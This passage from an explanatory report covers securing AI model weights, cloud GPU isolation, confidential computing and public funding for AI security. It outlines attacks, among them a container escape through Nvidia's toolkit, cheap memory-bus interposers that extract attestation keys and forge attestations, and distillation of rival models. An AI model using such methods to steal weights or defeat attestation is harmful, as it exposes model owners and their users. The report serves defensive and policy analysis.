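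Supporters of secrecy can reply that open models might lag further behind closed ones if developers protected their secrets better. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have several times accused Chinese AI companies of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another. If the accusations are true, those companies' speed is partly a result of copying and does not prove that protection is useless. However, the accusations do not show how much the copying helped, so the argument remains unsettled.

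A lead of a few months can also matter a great deal. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, defenders can use that time to fix them before criminals have an equally capable model. A thief who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions, and the developer cannot take it back. Some know-how stays valuable for years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training models on human feedback, the technique that made chatbots much easier to use. A rival who had obtained it early could have improved every later model.

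These arguments support different levels of protection for different assets. SL1 and SL2 are worthwhile on either view, since they cost little and stop leaks that even amateurs can exploit. A developer can then apply SL3 or SL4 to the weights of its newest models and relax the rules when a comparable open model appears. SL4 and SL5 are much harder to justify for know-how today, except for a few insights that would remain valuable for years.

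The highest security levels require secure buildings, staff clearances and separate suppliers, which can take years to arrange. A company that expects to need them for a future model therefore has to start planning before it knows how dangerous that model will be.

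## Cloud platforms, AI chips and data centres

Secure buildings and isolated machines are expensive, so many organisations that train or run AI models rent computers from a cloud provider. The provider controls the building, the chips and the software that starts every program, and its other customers may be using the same machine. A model owner who rents therefore has to consider threats from those customers and from the provider's own staff.

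### How customers share a machine

A server for AI usually holds several graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training and running models. The two main ways providers divide such a server are virtual machines and containers. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and a program called a hypervisor isolates it from the others. A container packages a program with the files it needs, but all the containers on a machine share one operating system. Containers start faster and use less memory, but a flaw in the shared operating system, or in a privileged tool that serves the containers, can expose every container on the machine.

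Provider and customer split the work of protecting all this. Contracts differ in detail, but the usual division looks like this.

| What needs protecting | Customer rents a virtual machine | Customer uses a managed AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Building, power and chips | Provider | Provider |
| Software that keeps customers apart | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system and GPU software in the rented machine | Customer | Provider |
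| Model, data and the list of people who can reach them | Customer | Customer |
| Credentials | Customer | Customer |

Customers often fail to secure their own part of a cloud system, as Hugging Face did when its settings let an intruder request cloud credentials. The provider's part is harder to judge because customers cannot inspect the software that separates them from each other.

### The 2025 flaw in Nvidia's container toolkit

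Containers cannot use a GPU by default. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, supplies a free toolkit that connects the two, and AI services on all the major clouds rely on it. *NVIDIAScape*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how a malicious container could use the toolkit to take over the whole machine.

Each time a container starts, the toolkit runs a set-up program that has full control of the machine. The program also accepted some settings from the container, which the customer writes, and one of those settings could make it run the customer's own code. Wiz did so with only three lines of configuration. This is another confused deputy problem, like the one with the HDF5 files at Hugging Face.

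The flaw was most dangerous on services that let customers run their own containers on shared GPUs, where one customer could have read, copied or altered the data and models of everyone else on the machine. A company that ran only its own containers faced less risk, though a tampered container from a public library could have done the same damage. Nvidia rated the flaw's severity 9.0 out of 10 and said in an advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), that an attacker could steal data, tamper with it or shut down the service.

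Wiz reported the flaw on 17 May 2025 at a hacking contest in Berlin, and Nvidia published its security bulletin 59 days later, on 15 July. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixed the flaw, and operators who could not upgrade immediately could switch off the faulty set-up step. Customers of managed services had to rely on their provider to install the fix. The American agency CISA knew of no exploitation as of 18 July, according to its assessment in the official vulnerability record (MITRE, 2025).

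The toolkit had a similar flaw in 2024, and Wiz had earlier used other container escapes to reach customer data at the AI service Replicate and the cloud provider DigitalOcean. Wiz concludes that containers are a weak barrier and that shared services need at least one strong barrier, such as virtual machines. Wiz sells cloud security, but its advice fits this case. If each customer's containers had run inside that customer's own virtual machine, the malicious container would have taken over only a machine the attacker was already renting.

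### Confidential computing on a GPU

Virtual machines protect customers from each other but not from the provider, whose administrators can normally read the memory of every virtual machine they host. An intruder who takes over the provider's software can do the same. Confidential computing is meant to prevent both by having the hardware keep data encrypted in memory.

On AI servers, confidential computing starts in the main processor, because Nvidia's version works only with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD chip. The processor gives each of these virtual machines its own encryption key, which the hypervisor never has, and uses it to encrypt data on its way to memory and decrypt it on the way back.

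The GPU cannot calculate with encrypted numbers, so weights and user data sit in its memory as plain text. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) found in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that a firewall protects this data on Nvidia's H100 chip by blocking the host computer from reading the GPU's memory and most of its controls. The operator could tap the connection between the processor and the GPU, so both ends encrypt the data they send across it, using keys they agree on at start-up.

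Before sending anything valuable, the model's owner needs to know that all of this is switched on. The evidence comes from attestation, a signed statement from a chip about its hardware and the software it is running. Each Nvidia GPU has a unique secret burned into it at the factory. When the GPU starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its own firmware to produce a signing key, then signs a report containing 64 records, each with a hash of one component. Software in the virtual machine checks that the signatures lead back to Nvidia, queries an Nvidia service for revoked certificates, and compares the hashes with Nvidia's list of expected values.

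Suppose the company with the bird app wants to run its model in a rented data centre without letting the provider copy it. Following NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the sequence is:

1. The company encrypts the weights, builds and signs the virtual machine that will run them, and leaves the decryption key in a key service on its own premises. It also writes a policy listing the conditions for releasing the key.
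2. The cloud provider sets up the hardware, turns on the GPU's confidential mode and starts the company's virtual machine.
3. A verifier sends the machine a fresh random number. The machine returns reports from the processor and the GPU, tied to that number so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
4. The verifier compares the reports with the approved values. It rejects unexpected firmware, disabled security features and revoked certificates.
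5. The key service checks who is asking and what the verifier found, then sends the key over a secure channel.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts naming birds.

The provider handles the encrypted file throughout and never gets the key. Even when every step works, attestation shows only that the approved software is running, and that software may contain a malicious package like the LiteLLM releases. Because the model still answers customers, a rival can copy it by distillation. A thief who gets into the virtual machine through a flaw in the company's own software can also read the weights there, so limits on outgoing traffic remain useful.

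Gu and colleagues also found gaps in the hardware's coverage. When they tried to read every position in the H100's 16-megabyte control area in confidential mode, 1,042 fields still returned a value, and Nvidia does not document what these fields do. The contents of commands to the GPU were encrypted, but much of the accompanying information was not, so a hostile host could follow the commands' progress and might repeat, reorder or drop some of them. The main route for computing work relies on closed software that the team could not assess. They reported the findings to Nvidia, and none of them provides a way to read the weights.

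### What the protection costs

Published measurements of the slowdown range from almost nothing to more than a third. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reported a 4 to 8 per cent loss in throughput (text produced per second) when running language models on the H100. The loss shrank as the system handled more requests at once.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested one H100 on Google's cloud for Mozilla and found a larger slowdown. Users waited 21.8 per cent longer for the first word from a 7-billion-parameter model and 27.8 per cent longer from a 30-billion-parameter model. Throughput fell by 15.0 and 17.5 per cent relative to normal speed. The paper reports drops of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because it divides by the slower, confidential figure. The larger model also reached its limit sooner,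 at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40.

Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) may explain much of the spread. They ran the same models with protection on and off on a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, and traced the slowdown to communication between the processor and the GPU. The GPU calculates as fast as before, but each instruction from the processor takes about 12 microseconds longer. One popular program sent about 185 instructions per step of text generation, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.51. Bundling the instructions removes most of that delay.

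| Test | Set-up | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, running models | 4 to 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, running models | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | 34 to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched software | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s, tuned software | About 1.5 to 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10 to 13% |

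The slowdown from encryption is harder to remove in training, because the GPUs constantly exchange results and have to encrypt all of them. Running models across several GPUs has the same problem on a smaller scale, and the slowdown is greatest for short answers to long questions.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business that has an interest in low figures, but their comparison is careful and includes bad results as well as good ones. A buyer without specialists to tune the software should probably stay closer to the advice of Wang and colleagues, which is to reserve 15 to 25 per cent extra capacity and then test. That is a real expense, but one that a hospital or ministry with sensitive data could reasonably pay.

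None of these benchmarks tested whether the protection works. Wang and colleagues ran theirs with Secure Boot, a standard check on start-up software, turned off.

### Attacks through the memory slot

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone who can open the server can defeat the protection cheaply (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). They built a small device that fits between a memory module and its slot and records the traffic. Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000, but theirs cost less than $1,000 in second-hand parts, and they assembled it with tweezers and a soldering iron.

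The device has access only to encrypted data. However, if the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted version is the same both times, so an observer who cannot read the data can still tell that it has been repeated.

Chuang and colleagues used this to steal the key behind Intel's attestations. To sign something, Intel's software builds a table of numbers, then looks up entries according to the digits of the secret key. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of each entry as the processor wrote it, then watched which entries the processor read back. Each lookup revealed a few digits, and one signature was enough to recover the whole key. The machine was fully updated, and Intel's system rated it fully trustworthy.

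With that key they could sign a false attestation for any computer. They also presented another machine's GPU attestation as their own, which let them run AI programs with no protection while passing Nvidia's checks. In the bird company's case, the verifier at step 4 would receive convincing evidence and the key service would send the key to the thief. On AMD's newest server chips, the researchers extracted signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine.

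A TEE.fail attacker needs physical access to the server's memory slots and must modify the operating system's kernel, the system's most privileged part. The attack takes three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). It works on the DDR5 memory in current servers, while two attacks published a month earlier, Battering RAM and Wiretap, worked only on older DDR4 memory.

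The parts for the attack fit within the $1,000 budget of OC1, RAND's lowest grade of attacker, but a hobbyist cannot get physical access to a server in a large provider's data centre. An employee might, and so might a state that recruits or coerces one. The attack is easiest for people who own the machine. Some blockchain services let anyone add a computer to the network if it passes attestation, and the researchers broke several of these services.

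Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the company does not promise its technology will stop physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Both companies had documented this limit before the attack. Intel also told the researchers that an update cannot change how existing processors encrypt memory. An older Intel design for personal computers resisted such attacks but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel gave up the stronger encryption to protect up to a terabyte.

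The vendors' position is defensible, but they promise less than many customers think they are buying. Customers adopt confidential computing so that they do not have to trust the operator, yet the chip makers assume that the operator secures the building. RAND includes confidential computing in SL4, but the leading state attackers that SL4 is meant to stop are well placed to recruit a data-centre technician. The technology still stops an intruder who has taken over the provider's software remotely, which is probably the more common threat.

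Some attacks on these systems do not require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root attestation secret from an older generation of AMD server chips. Researchers reported in April 2026 that a malicious host could infer data from Intel's confidential machines by watching how programs use shared parts of the processor. According to Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), programmers can prevent this by following the company's guidance on writing software.

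Until better hardware arrives, the main remedy is to check where a machine is as well as what it is running. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that each organisation sign a certificate for the unique identifier of every processor it owns. Besides checking the attestation, a customer would check that the identifier appears on a certificate from, for example, a known cloud provider. A false attestation signed with a key that an attacker extracted from their own machine would fail, because that machine's identifier has no certificate. The extra check takes about 5 milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips, and AMD has one for cloud providers.

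These certificates show who manages a machine but not how well they protect it. Sakurai leaves out attackers who can access the organisation's own hardware, so customers who rely on the scheme must still trust the provider, at least to supervise its technicians.

### Outages and dependence on a few suppliers

Confidential computing does not protect availability. The host's operator can switch off a confidential virtual machine at any time, and Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's design is not intended to prevent this.

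In 2026 Iranian strikes hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf, making the availability of cloud services a military matter. Cloud providers usually group data centres into regions with several separate sites, so that a fire or power cut at one site leaves the others running. This design assumes that accidents happen independently, but an attacker with drones or missiles can aim at several sites in a region on the same day.

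Operators can protect a service against the loss of a data centre by keeping a working copy in another region. This is routine for a website. An AI service also needs spare GPUs at the second site, which are expensive to leave idle, and rules that keep data inside the country may forbid using a site abroad. A hospital could keep a smaller model on its own machines to handle urgent cases when the cloud is down. Whether governments should help to defend or repair data centres, as they do power stations, depends partly on whether they class data centres as critical infrastructure.

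Spreading work across two cloud providers helps against a strike or a bankruptcy, but less against faults in technology the providers share. The flaw in Nvidia's toolkit affected services on every major cloud, so switching providers would probably not have avoided it. Attestation adds another shared dependency. Nvidia runs the services that list revoked certificates and expected values, and a strict verifier that cannot reach them will not approve a GPU. An outage of these services could stop new confidential machines from starting in many data centres at once, though those already running should continue. Customers can reduce this risk by storing recent copies of the services' responses, but they would then learn later about a revoked chip.

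### The December 2026 findings on encryption

Nearly every defence described so far relies on cryptography, which is used to sign model files and attestations, encrypt weights and secure administrators' connections to the cloud.

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so fixing a particular program will not remove them. The companies told the US government first, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say that there is no immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods that rest on different mathematics and are meant to resist future quantum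 computers.

The US National Security Agency had already warned on 2 December of "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, had been told more and was calmer. He said that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but that people should not worry about their bank accounts, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

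Nobody has said publicly which algorithms are weak, how much computing an attack would take, or whether anyone else has found the same weaknesses. The remedy is to adopt post-quantum standards, which replace public-key cryptography, the kind that lets strangers agree on a secret key or check each other's signatures. The weaknesses are therefore probably in public-key cryptography rather than in AES, the method that encrypts stored files and computer memory. Bloomingbit (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that the research did not break RSA-2048, a public-key standard common in online finance. That would leave fewer algorithms that could be affected, but neither company has confirmed it.

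OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods several years from now, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Britain's NCSC has set much later targets. It wants organisations with valuable data or critical systems to complete the most urgent work by 1 January 2031, and everyone to finish by 2035. It kept those dates after the American warning. Whitehouse considers them sufficient, though he is keeping them under review and wants organisations that can move faster to do so. The opposition leader, Kemi Badenoch, said 2031 is too long to wait, according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*.

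It is hard to say who is right while the details are secret. The two companies know the most about the findings, and their deadline is about four years earlier than the British one. But they are young firms with modern software and plenty of engineers, and few hospitals or rail operators could match their pace. Whitehouse says about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. The internal networks of large organisations will be slower to get it. In LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*, he compares the task to the Y2K bug, which made organisations check their software before the year 2000.

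Some data needs protection before the deadlines, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once an attack becomes practical. This year's model weights may be worth little by then, but medical records used for training will still be sensitive. Organisations should therefore first protect the connections that carry data that will stay sensitive longest.

Attestation may be the slowest part to change. Today's chips sign attestation reports with older public-key methods, and the secret that identifies an Nvidia GPU is burned in at the factory and can't be replaced by an update. If the new weaknesses affect those signatures, an attacker might be able to forge an attestation without touching a memory slot, and some owners would have to buy new chips to be safe. The NCSC advises organisations to find out their cloud provider's plans for post-quantum cryptography.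 Organisations that rely on confidential computing also need to ask the chip makers about their plans.

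## Public money for AI security

Governments can help pay for AI security measures such as outside testing, spare GPUs in a second region and new encryption. National strategies seldom give an amount for this spending, so most figures come from budget documents, grant announcements and answers to parliamentary questions. In the programmes compared here, governments put much more money into computing capacity, and into AI tools that defend other systems, than into protecting AI itself.

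### How the money reaches AI systems

Research grants are the most direct way to fund AI security. In March 2026, the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre (ECCC), an EU body that manages cybersecurity grants, invited applications for SecureAI, a €21.2 million topic. According to ECCC's *Cybersecurity* (2026), applicants should find ways to detect and resist data poisoning, backdoors and other attacks on models. EU Funding Assistance's *Enhancing the Security, Privacy and Robustness of AI Models and Systems*, a copy of the official entry, lists five expected grants of €3 million to €4 million each. The topic is well chosen, since scanners still miss many backdoors and developers cannot count on later training to remove them.

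Governments also set up research centres. The UK announced its Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) in November 2024, with the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and the company Plexal as partners. The first £8.2 million came from the government's Integrated Security Fund, according to LASR (2024). In the United States, NIST announced in December 2025 that it was giving the nonprofit MITRE $20 million for two centres, one on AI in manufacturing and the other on using AI to protect critical infrastructure.

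Small firms can get help through centres such as LASR. Its ten-week scheme, run by Plexal, offered them funding, mentoring and access to tools while they built and tested AI security products. Cisco, which sells network equipment and security software, sponsored a later round on AI supply chains alongside the government, according to Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups*.

The EU offers more money for small firms, but to help them use AI for security rather than to secure AI itself. In September 2026, the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre offered €20 million for AI-powered products that small companies can use to detect threats and respond to incidents (ECCC, 2026). A small company with its own AI model could use such a product to spot a suspicious login sooner, which would help protect the model, but no more than it would protect the company's payroll data.

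Training money mostly goes to teaching people to build or use AI. India's AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, sets aside ₹882.94 crore (about ₹8.8 billion) for skills, according to *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a reply to parliament from the electronics and IT ministry (MeitY). The money pays for fellowships and for laboratories that teach basic data and AI courses. LASR supports doctoral students in the much narrower field of AI security.

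Governments can also buy protection. In December 2025, the ECCC invited bids to build a European facility for testing post-quantum cryptography. Such purchases can be slow. Bidding on the ECCC's purchases for ENSOC, a group of eight countries that share threat information, began in May 2024. One part of the contract attracted no successful candidate, and the ECCC started a new procedure for it only in February 2026, according to its *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026).

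Finally, a government can give an agency more staff or a larger operating budget. The EU has set aside €45.6 million for a reserve of incident responders and a platform where manufacturers will report security flaws, according to the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Implementing Decision amending Implementing Decision C(2025) 1839* (2026). AI companies, like other organizations, may benefit from both.

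### Announced, appropriated and spent

Governments usually announce funding before a legislature appropriates it (gives legal permission to spend it). An agency then promises the money to particular recipients and pays them as they do the work. The amount can shrink at any step, and an announcement can include money that was already in an earlier budget.

In March 2025, the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre (ECCC) announced €390 million for the EU's 2025 to 2027 cybersecurity programme (ECCC, 2025). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy put the total at €441.6 million by including cybersecurity projects that the European Commission runs itself, and noted that the EU's long-term budget had already earmarked much of the money. Seven months after the announcement, the ECCC moved €35 million, or 9 per cent of its €390 million, to AI Gigafactories, which are very large facilities for training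 AI models (ECCC, 2025). This left €355 million for cybersecurity.

The table sorts seven programmes and grant calls by what the money protects or buys. Horizon Europe is the EU's research programme, and Digital Europe helps organisations adopt technology.

| Programme | Security of AI | AI for security | Computing capacity | General cybersecurity | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's two MITRE centres | Unknown part of $20 million | Unknown part of $20 million | None | None | Awarded, December 2025 |
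| LASR, UK | £8.22 million | None | None | None | Announced, November 2024 |
| Horizon Europe, 2025 call | None | €40 million | None | €50.55 million | Projects chosen, contracts in preparation |
| Horizon Europe, 2026 call | €21.2 million | None | None | €35 million | Applications closed, September 2026 |
| Digital Europe, September 2026 call | Unknown part of the next column | €35 million | None | €61 million | Open until January 2027 |
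| AI Gigafactories, EU | None | None | €35 million | None | Moved from the cybersecurity budget, October 2025 |
| IndiaAI Mission | At most ₹20.46 crore | None | ₹4,563.36 crore | None | Approved, March 2024; partly paid |

Some of these sums, such as the $20 million for NIST's two centres, are hard to classify. NIST does not say how it divides the money between them. The cybersecurity centre will develop AI agents for defenders, which is AI for security, but NIST also wants the centres to reduce the risks of relying on insecure AI. Most of the manufacturing centre's share fits none of the four columns.

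The minister who announced LASR spoke vaguely of an "AI arms race", but LASR's later invitations to companies concern AI supply chains and AI infrastructure. The table therefore counts the whole sum as funding for the security of AI, although some of LASR's work may concern attackers who use AI.

The Digital Europe figure combines the €20 million for small firms with €15 million for AI tools that public authorities and other defenders can use. Applicants for the €15 million must also consider the security of those tools, so part of the money will protect AI.

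The three EU calls in the table total €242.75 million. About 9 per cent is clearly for security of AI, 31 per cent is for AI for security, and the remaining 60 per cent is for general cybersecurity, such as post-quantum cryptography and support for complying with EU law. The headings that mention AI add up to €96.2 million, more than four times the amount that is clearly for protecting AI. General cybersecurity funding can also help AI developers, because most intrusions described so far used ordinary weaknesses.

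The mix may not change much in 2027. Tirtea (2026), in *ECCC*, lists €71.8 million of Horizon Europe topics for March 2027, including AI for cybersecurity and secure computing from small devices to the cloud, but no direct successor to SecureAI.

### The safety line in the IndiaAI Mission

India's cabinet approved ₹10,371.92 crore over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, or about $1.25 billion at the exchange rate of the time. MeitY divides it into seven areas of work and an allowance for overheads. One area, "Safe & Trusted AI", gets ₹20.46 crore (about $2.5 million), or about 0.2% of the total.

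20.46 ÷ 10,371.92 = 0.00197, or about 0.2 per cent

The mission plans to spend about 0.2 per cent of its budget on safety and 44 per cent, or 223 times as much, on computing capacity. Its allowance for overheads is five times the safety budget.

Even 0.2 per cent overstates the share of money for AI security. The ministry chose eight projects for the safety line, and their titles mostly concern bias, fairness, auditing and explaining a model's decisions. Two refer to privacy, and work on that could help keep training data confidential. No title refers to poisoning, stolen model weights or intrusions. A government release quoted by Lokmat Times in February 2026 describes the safety work similarly but adds deepfake detection.

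The 0.2 per cent is only the share that India set aside for safety by name. The true share that protects AI systems could be higher, because other budget lines may include some security spending. For example, the mission pays private cloud companies for access to their chips, and those companies presumably spend some of their income on locks, staff and software updates.

The mission has spent far less than planned. Its first budget, for 2024–25, was ₹552 crore, which the government later cut to ₹173 crore, according to Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget*. The mission spent ₹19.24 crore that year, according to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026). The government then budgeted ₹2,000 crore for 2025–26, cut that to ₹800 crore, and budgeted ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. If the mission spends all of the ₹800 crore and ₹1,000 crore, it will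 have used about 18 per cent of its total budget after three of its five financial years.

By 9 February 2026, the mission's managing body had received ₹400.94 crore, or 3.9 per cent of the total, according to a parliamentary reply cited by the website veda.ng. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, writes that the mission had already "disbursed" more than ₹1,100 crore in computing subsidies. The larger figure most likely includes subsidies the government has promised but not yet paid. According to veda.ng, the government has published planned but not actual spending for each area, so outsiders can't tell how much of the ₹20.46 crore has reached the eight projects.

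### An aim without a budget

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Its stated policy includes hardening government and private systems and protecting American intellectual property from theft, but the order specifies no funding amount for either aim.

The president gave the White House budget office 30 days to determine whether any existing federal grant programmes had "available and relevant funding" for applicants developing AI to detect software vulnerabilities. The office could have answered that none did, and any money it found would be taken from other uses of the grants.

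The president also told agencies to make security tools easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get, and to expand a hiring scheme for cybersecurity specialists. The whole order is "subject to the availability of appropriations", a standard phrase in executive orders because only Congress can appropriate federal money. An agency without money for the work can do little more than reassign its own staff.

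The order's one grant provision also concerns AI for security. Better tools for finding software flaws could help an AI company check its own code, but the protection of model weights and research secrets, which the stated aim would cover, gets no grant provision at all. (The order's voluntary arrangements with AI developers are a separate matter.)

NIST similarly says it will rely on "existing resources" to carry forward the AI plan behind its MITRE centres, so the $20 million award may have come from money NIST already had.

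### Security conditions on public computing

When a government pays for computers, it can require the people who run or use them to protect them. Such a requirement can achieve more than a small research grant because it applies to a much larger sum. By October 2025, the EU had 19 AI Factories, publicly supported computing centres for AI, in 16 countries. The European Commission has set aside €192.3 million for the data that AI Factories will use, mainly through shared European collections. Its list of large budget items has no separate sum for securing that data.

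The EU's most visible funding conditions concern ownership. ECCC (2025) limits its Digital Europe cybersecurity grants and contracts to organisations established in, and controlled from, eligible countries. SecureAI has a similar rule. The European Commission applies restrictions to a planned €16 million network of facilities where companies will test AI products, on the grounds that staff will see confidential information about the products, sensitive public and private data, and algorithms that are not yet on sale.

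Ownership rules reduce the risk that a foreign government will order an operator to hand over data, or that a rival will gain access by investing in the operator. They do little to prevent most of the attacks described in earlier sections. For example, the intruder at Hugging Face could have used the administrator account just as effectively if a European company had owned the servers.

Technical conditions on funding would address those attacks. If the company with the bird app applied for subsidised time on a public AI computer, the funder could require the operator to give each customer a separate virtual machine, keep credentials off the machines that open datasets, log access to weights and have outsiders test the system every year. It could require the bird company to pin its software versions and report a stolen credential within a day. The operator should do most of this work, because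 it can set up the protection once for hundreds of users, while a small company would have to hire someone.

India would have to put such conditions into contracts, because its mission rents chips from private providers. It has a lot of bargaining power where it pays a large part of the bill. According to press reports collected by veda.ng, the subsidy for Sarvam, an Indian model developer, covered ₹98.68 crore of a ₹246.71 crore bill, or 40 per cent. The subsidy is nearly five times the mission's entire safety budget, so a modest security condition on it could matter more than all eight safety projects.

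Every funding condition reduces the number of organisations that can apply. The EU's ownership rules already allow for this. The Cyber Solidarity Act, a 2025 law on shared cyber defence, requires the ECCC to check at least every two years whether European-controlled companies can supply the equipment that threat-sharing centres need. If they can't, the centres may buy from other companies.

### Who should pay

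The main argument for subsidy is that a breach often harms people outside the company that could have prevented it. Attackers who stole LiteLLM's publishing credential exposed organisations that had never chosen to install its software. A company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on preventing such breaches.

Suppose a security measure would cost the bird company €50,000 a year and cut its yearly chance of a serious breach from 10 to 5 per cent. A breach would cost the company €400,000 and cost its customers and suppliers €2 million.

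| | Loss from a breach | Yearly benefit of cutting the chance by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| The company | €400,000 | €20,000 |
| Everyone else | €2,000,000 | €100,000 |
| Total | €2,400,000 | €120,000 |

The company would save €20,000 a year by spending €50,000, so it does not buy the measure, although the total benefit is €120,000. A grant of a little over €30,000 would change its decision and save other people €100,000 a year. A law that made the company pay for everyone's losses might do the same without public money. But such a law would have less effect on a small company that would go bankrupt if it had to pay €2 million.

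Research has a similar problem. If one company pays for a better way to detect backdoors and publishes it, its rivals benefit for free. If it keeps the method secret, most models go unchecked. Either way, companies will probably fund less of this research than would benefit everyone, which is a good reason for grants such as SecureAI.

The argument against subsidy is that the companies with the most valuable models can afford to protect them. NIST's $20 million is about 0.007 per cent of what private investors put into American AI in 2025, by Stanford HAI's estimate. A leading developer would lose a great deal if a rival stole its weights, so it already has a strong reason to guard them. A grant might only replace money the company would have spent anyway, in which case taxpayers would be paying to protect an asset whose profits go to shareholders.

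That argument is strong for SL1 to SL3 on RAND's scale, which mostly require spending that a rich company can afford. It is weaker for SL5, because RAND thought companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. But that help could be expertise and intelligence, and the company could still pay for the buildings and hardware.

Large developers may still spend less on security than the public would want, because a stolen model could also harm people outside the company. But they can afford the extra protection without a grant. A legal duty, or a condition on something they want from the state, would make them spend more without using public money.

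Governments have tried ways of sharing the cost. UKAuthority describes LASR's funding as "catalytic", meaning that the state pays first and invites industry to add more. Cisco has become a sponsor, but it sells security products and so has its own reasons to pay for this research. In India, the Sarvam subsidy is reportedly a loan that may convert into a government stake of 1 to 2 per cent, which would give taxpayers some return if the company succeeds.

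Leading AI companies also fund research through the Frontier Model Forum, a body they set up. One round of its AI Safety Fund gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients, according to the forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The grants averaged about half a million dollars, compared with at least €3 million for a typical SecureAI grant, and the round also covered biosecurity and other subjects. These wealthy companies could pay much more, but researchers who depend on them might hesitate to publish embarrassing findings.

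Public money therefore seems best spent on research that everyone can use, and on small suppliers whose failures would harm many others. Large developers should pay for their own defences, including any that a government requires.

### Whether the money has improved security

The fullest account of results is ECCC's report on 2025, which mostly counts activity and does not show whether any organisation became harder to attack. The centre was managing 165 Digital Europe projects at the end of the year. Their products included 25 tools for monitoring logs, 23 for sharing or analysing information about threats, and 20 for finding vulnerabilities. AI was the most common technology in these projects, but only three tools were in the category for AI itself.

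One target is for 150 "users and communities" to have access to the EU's cybersecurity facilities by 2027, but it is unclear whether this means individual users or communities. The ECCC reports more than 4,000 individual users from about 20 communities, so it has far exceeded the target counting users, but reached about an eighth of it counting communities. The ECCC was still developing better indicators with its governing board in 2026.

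Much of the money is also too recent to have had an effect. The ECCC made no payments to its Horizon Europe projects in 2025 and expected to process payments in 2026 for projects from a 2023 call. The €40 million for generative AI in cybersecurity was not yet under contract when the centre wrote its report.

The ECCC received 265 proposals for the 2025 Horizon Europe call and chose 15, or about 6 per cent. That suggests researchers would use a larger budget, though some of the rejected proposals were probably weak. But the EU also offered €15 million in 2025 to help move public-key systems to post-quantum methods, and the three successful projects asked for only €9.7 million. More organisations may apply since the warnings of December 2026.

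The ECCC could get better evidence of whether its grants improve security by comparing small firms that narrowly win one with those that narrowly miss out, since the two groups are probably similar. Outside testers could attack both groups' systems before the grants start and again two years later. If the funded firms improved more, the grants probably helped. A clear answer would need several dozen firms in each group, which a single round of large research grants cannot provide. The €20 million for small firms might provide enough, and because applications are open until January 2027, the ECCC could still plan the tests before it pays out any money.

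## Voluntary agreements between government and AI companies in the United States

Large AI developers can hire their own engineers and guards, but they cannot buy classified intelligence about who is trying to steal from them. The US government has offered to share some of this intelligence, test companies' defences and help after a breach. In return, it wants companies to report what they see and let officials examine powerful models before release. The Trump administration has set out this exchange in an action plan, an executive order, a memorandum and an accord with six companies.

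### What each side offers

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, contains the fullest list of government offers to AI companies. Most of it concerns the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies, but one paragraph directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to help willing companies secure their most advanced AI, including against distillation.

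| What agencies may offer | Where it could help |
|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Learning which group is targeting a company, and how, before it succeeds |
| Joint red-team exercises, in which friendly experts attack a system | Finding routes like Cathedral's, through outside software |
| Help with vetting staff | Insiders in the pay of a rival or a state |
| Joint security research that companies cannot do alone | Special hardware for SL5, which nobody could buy in 2024 |
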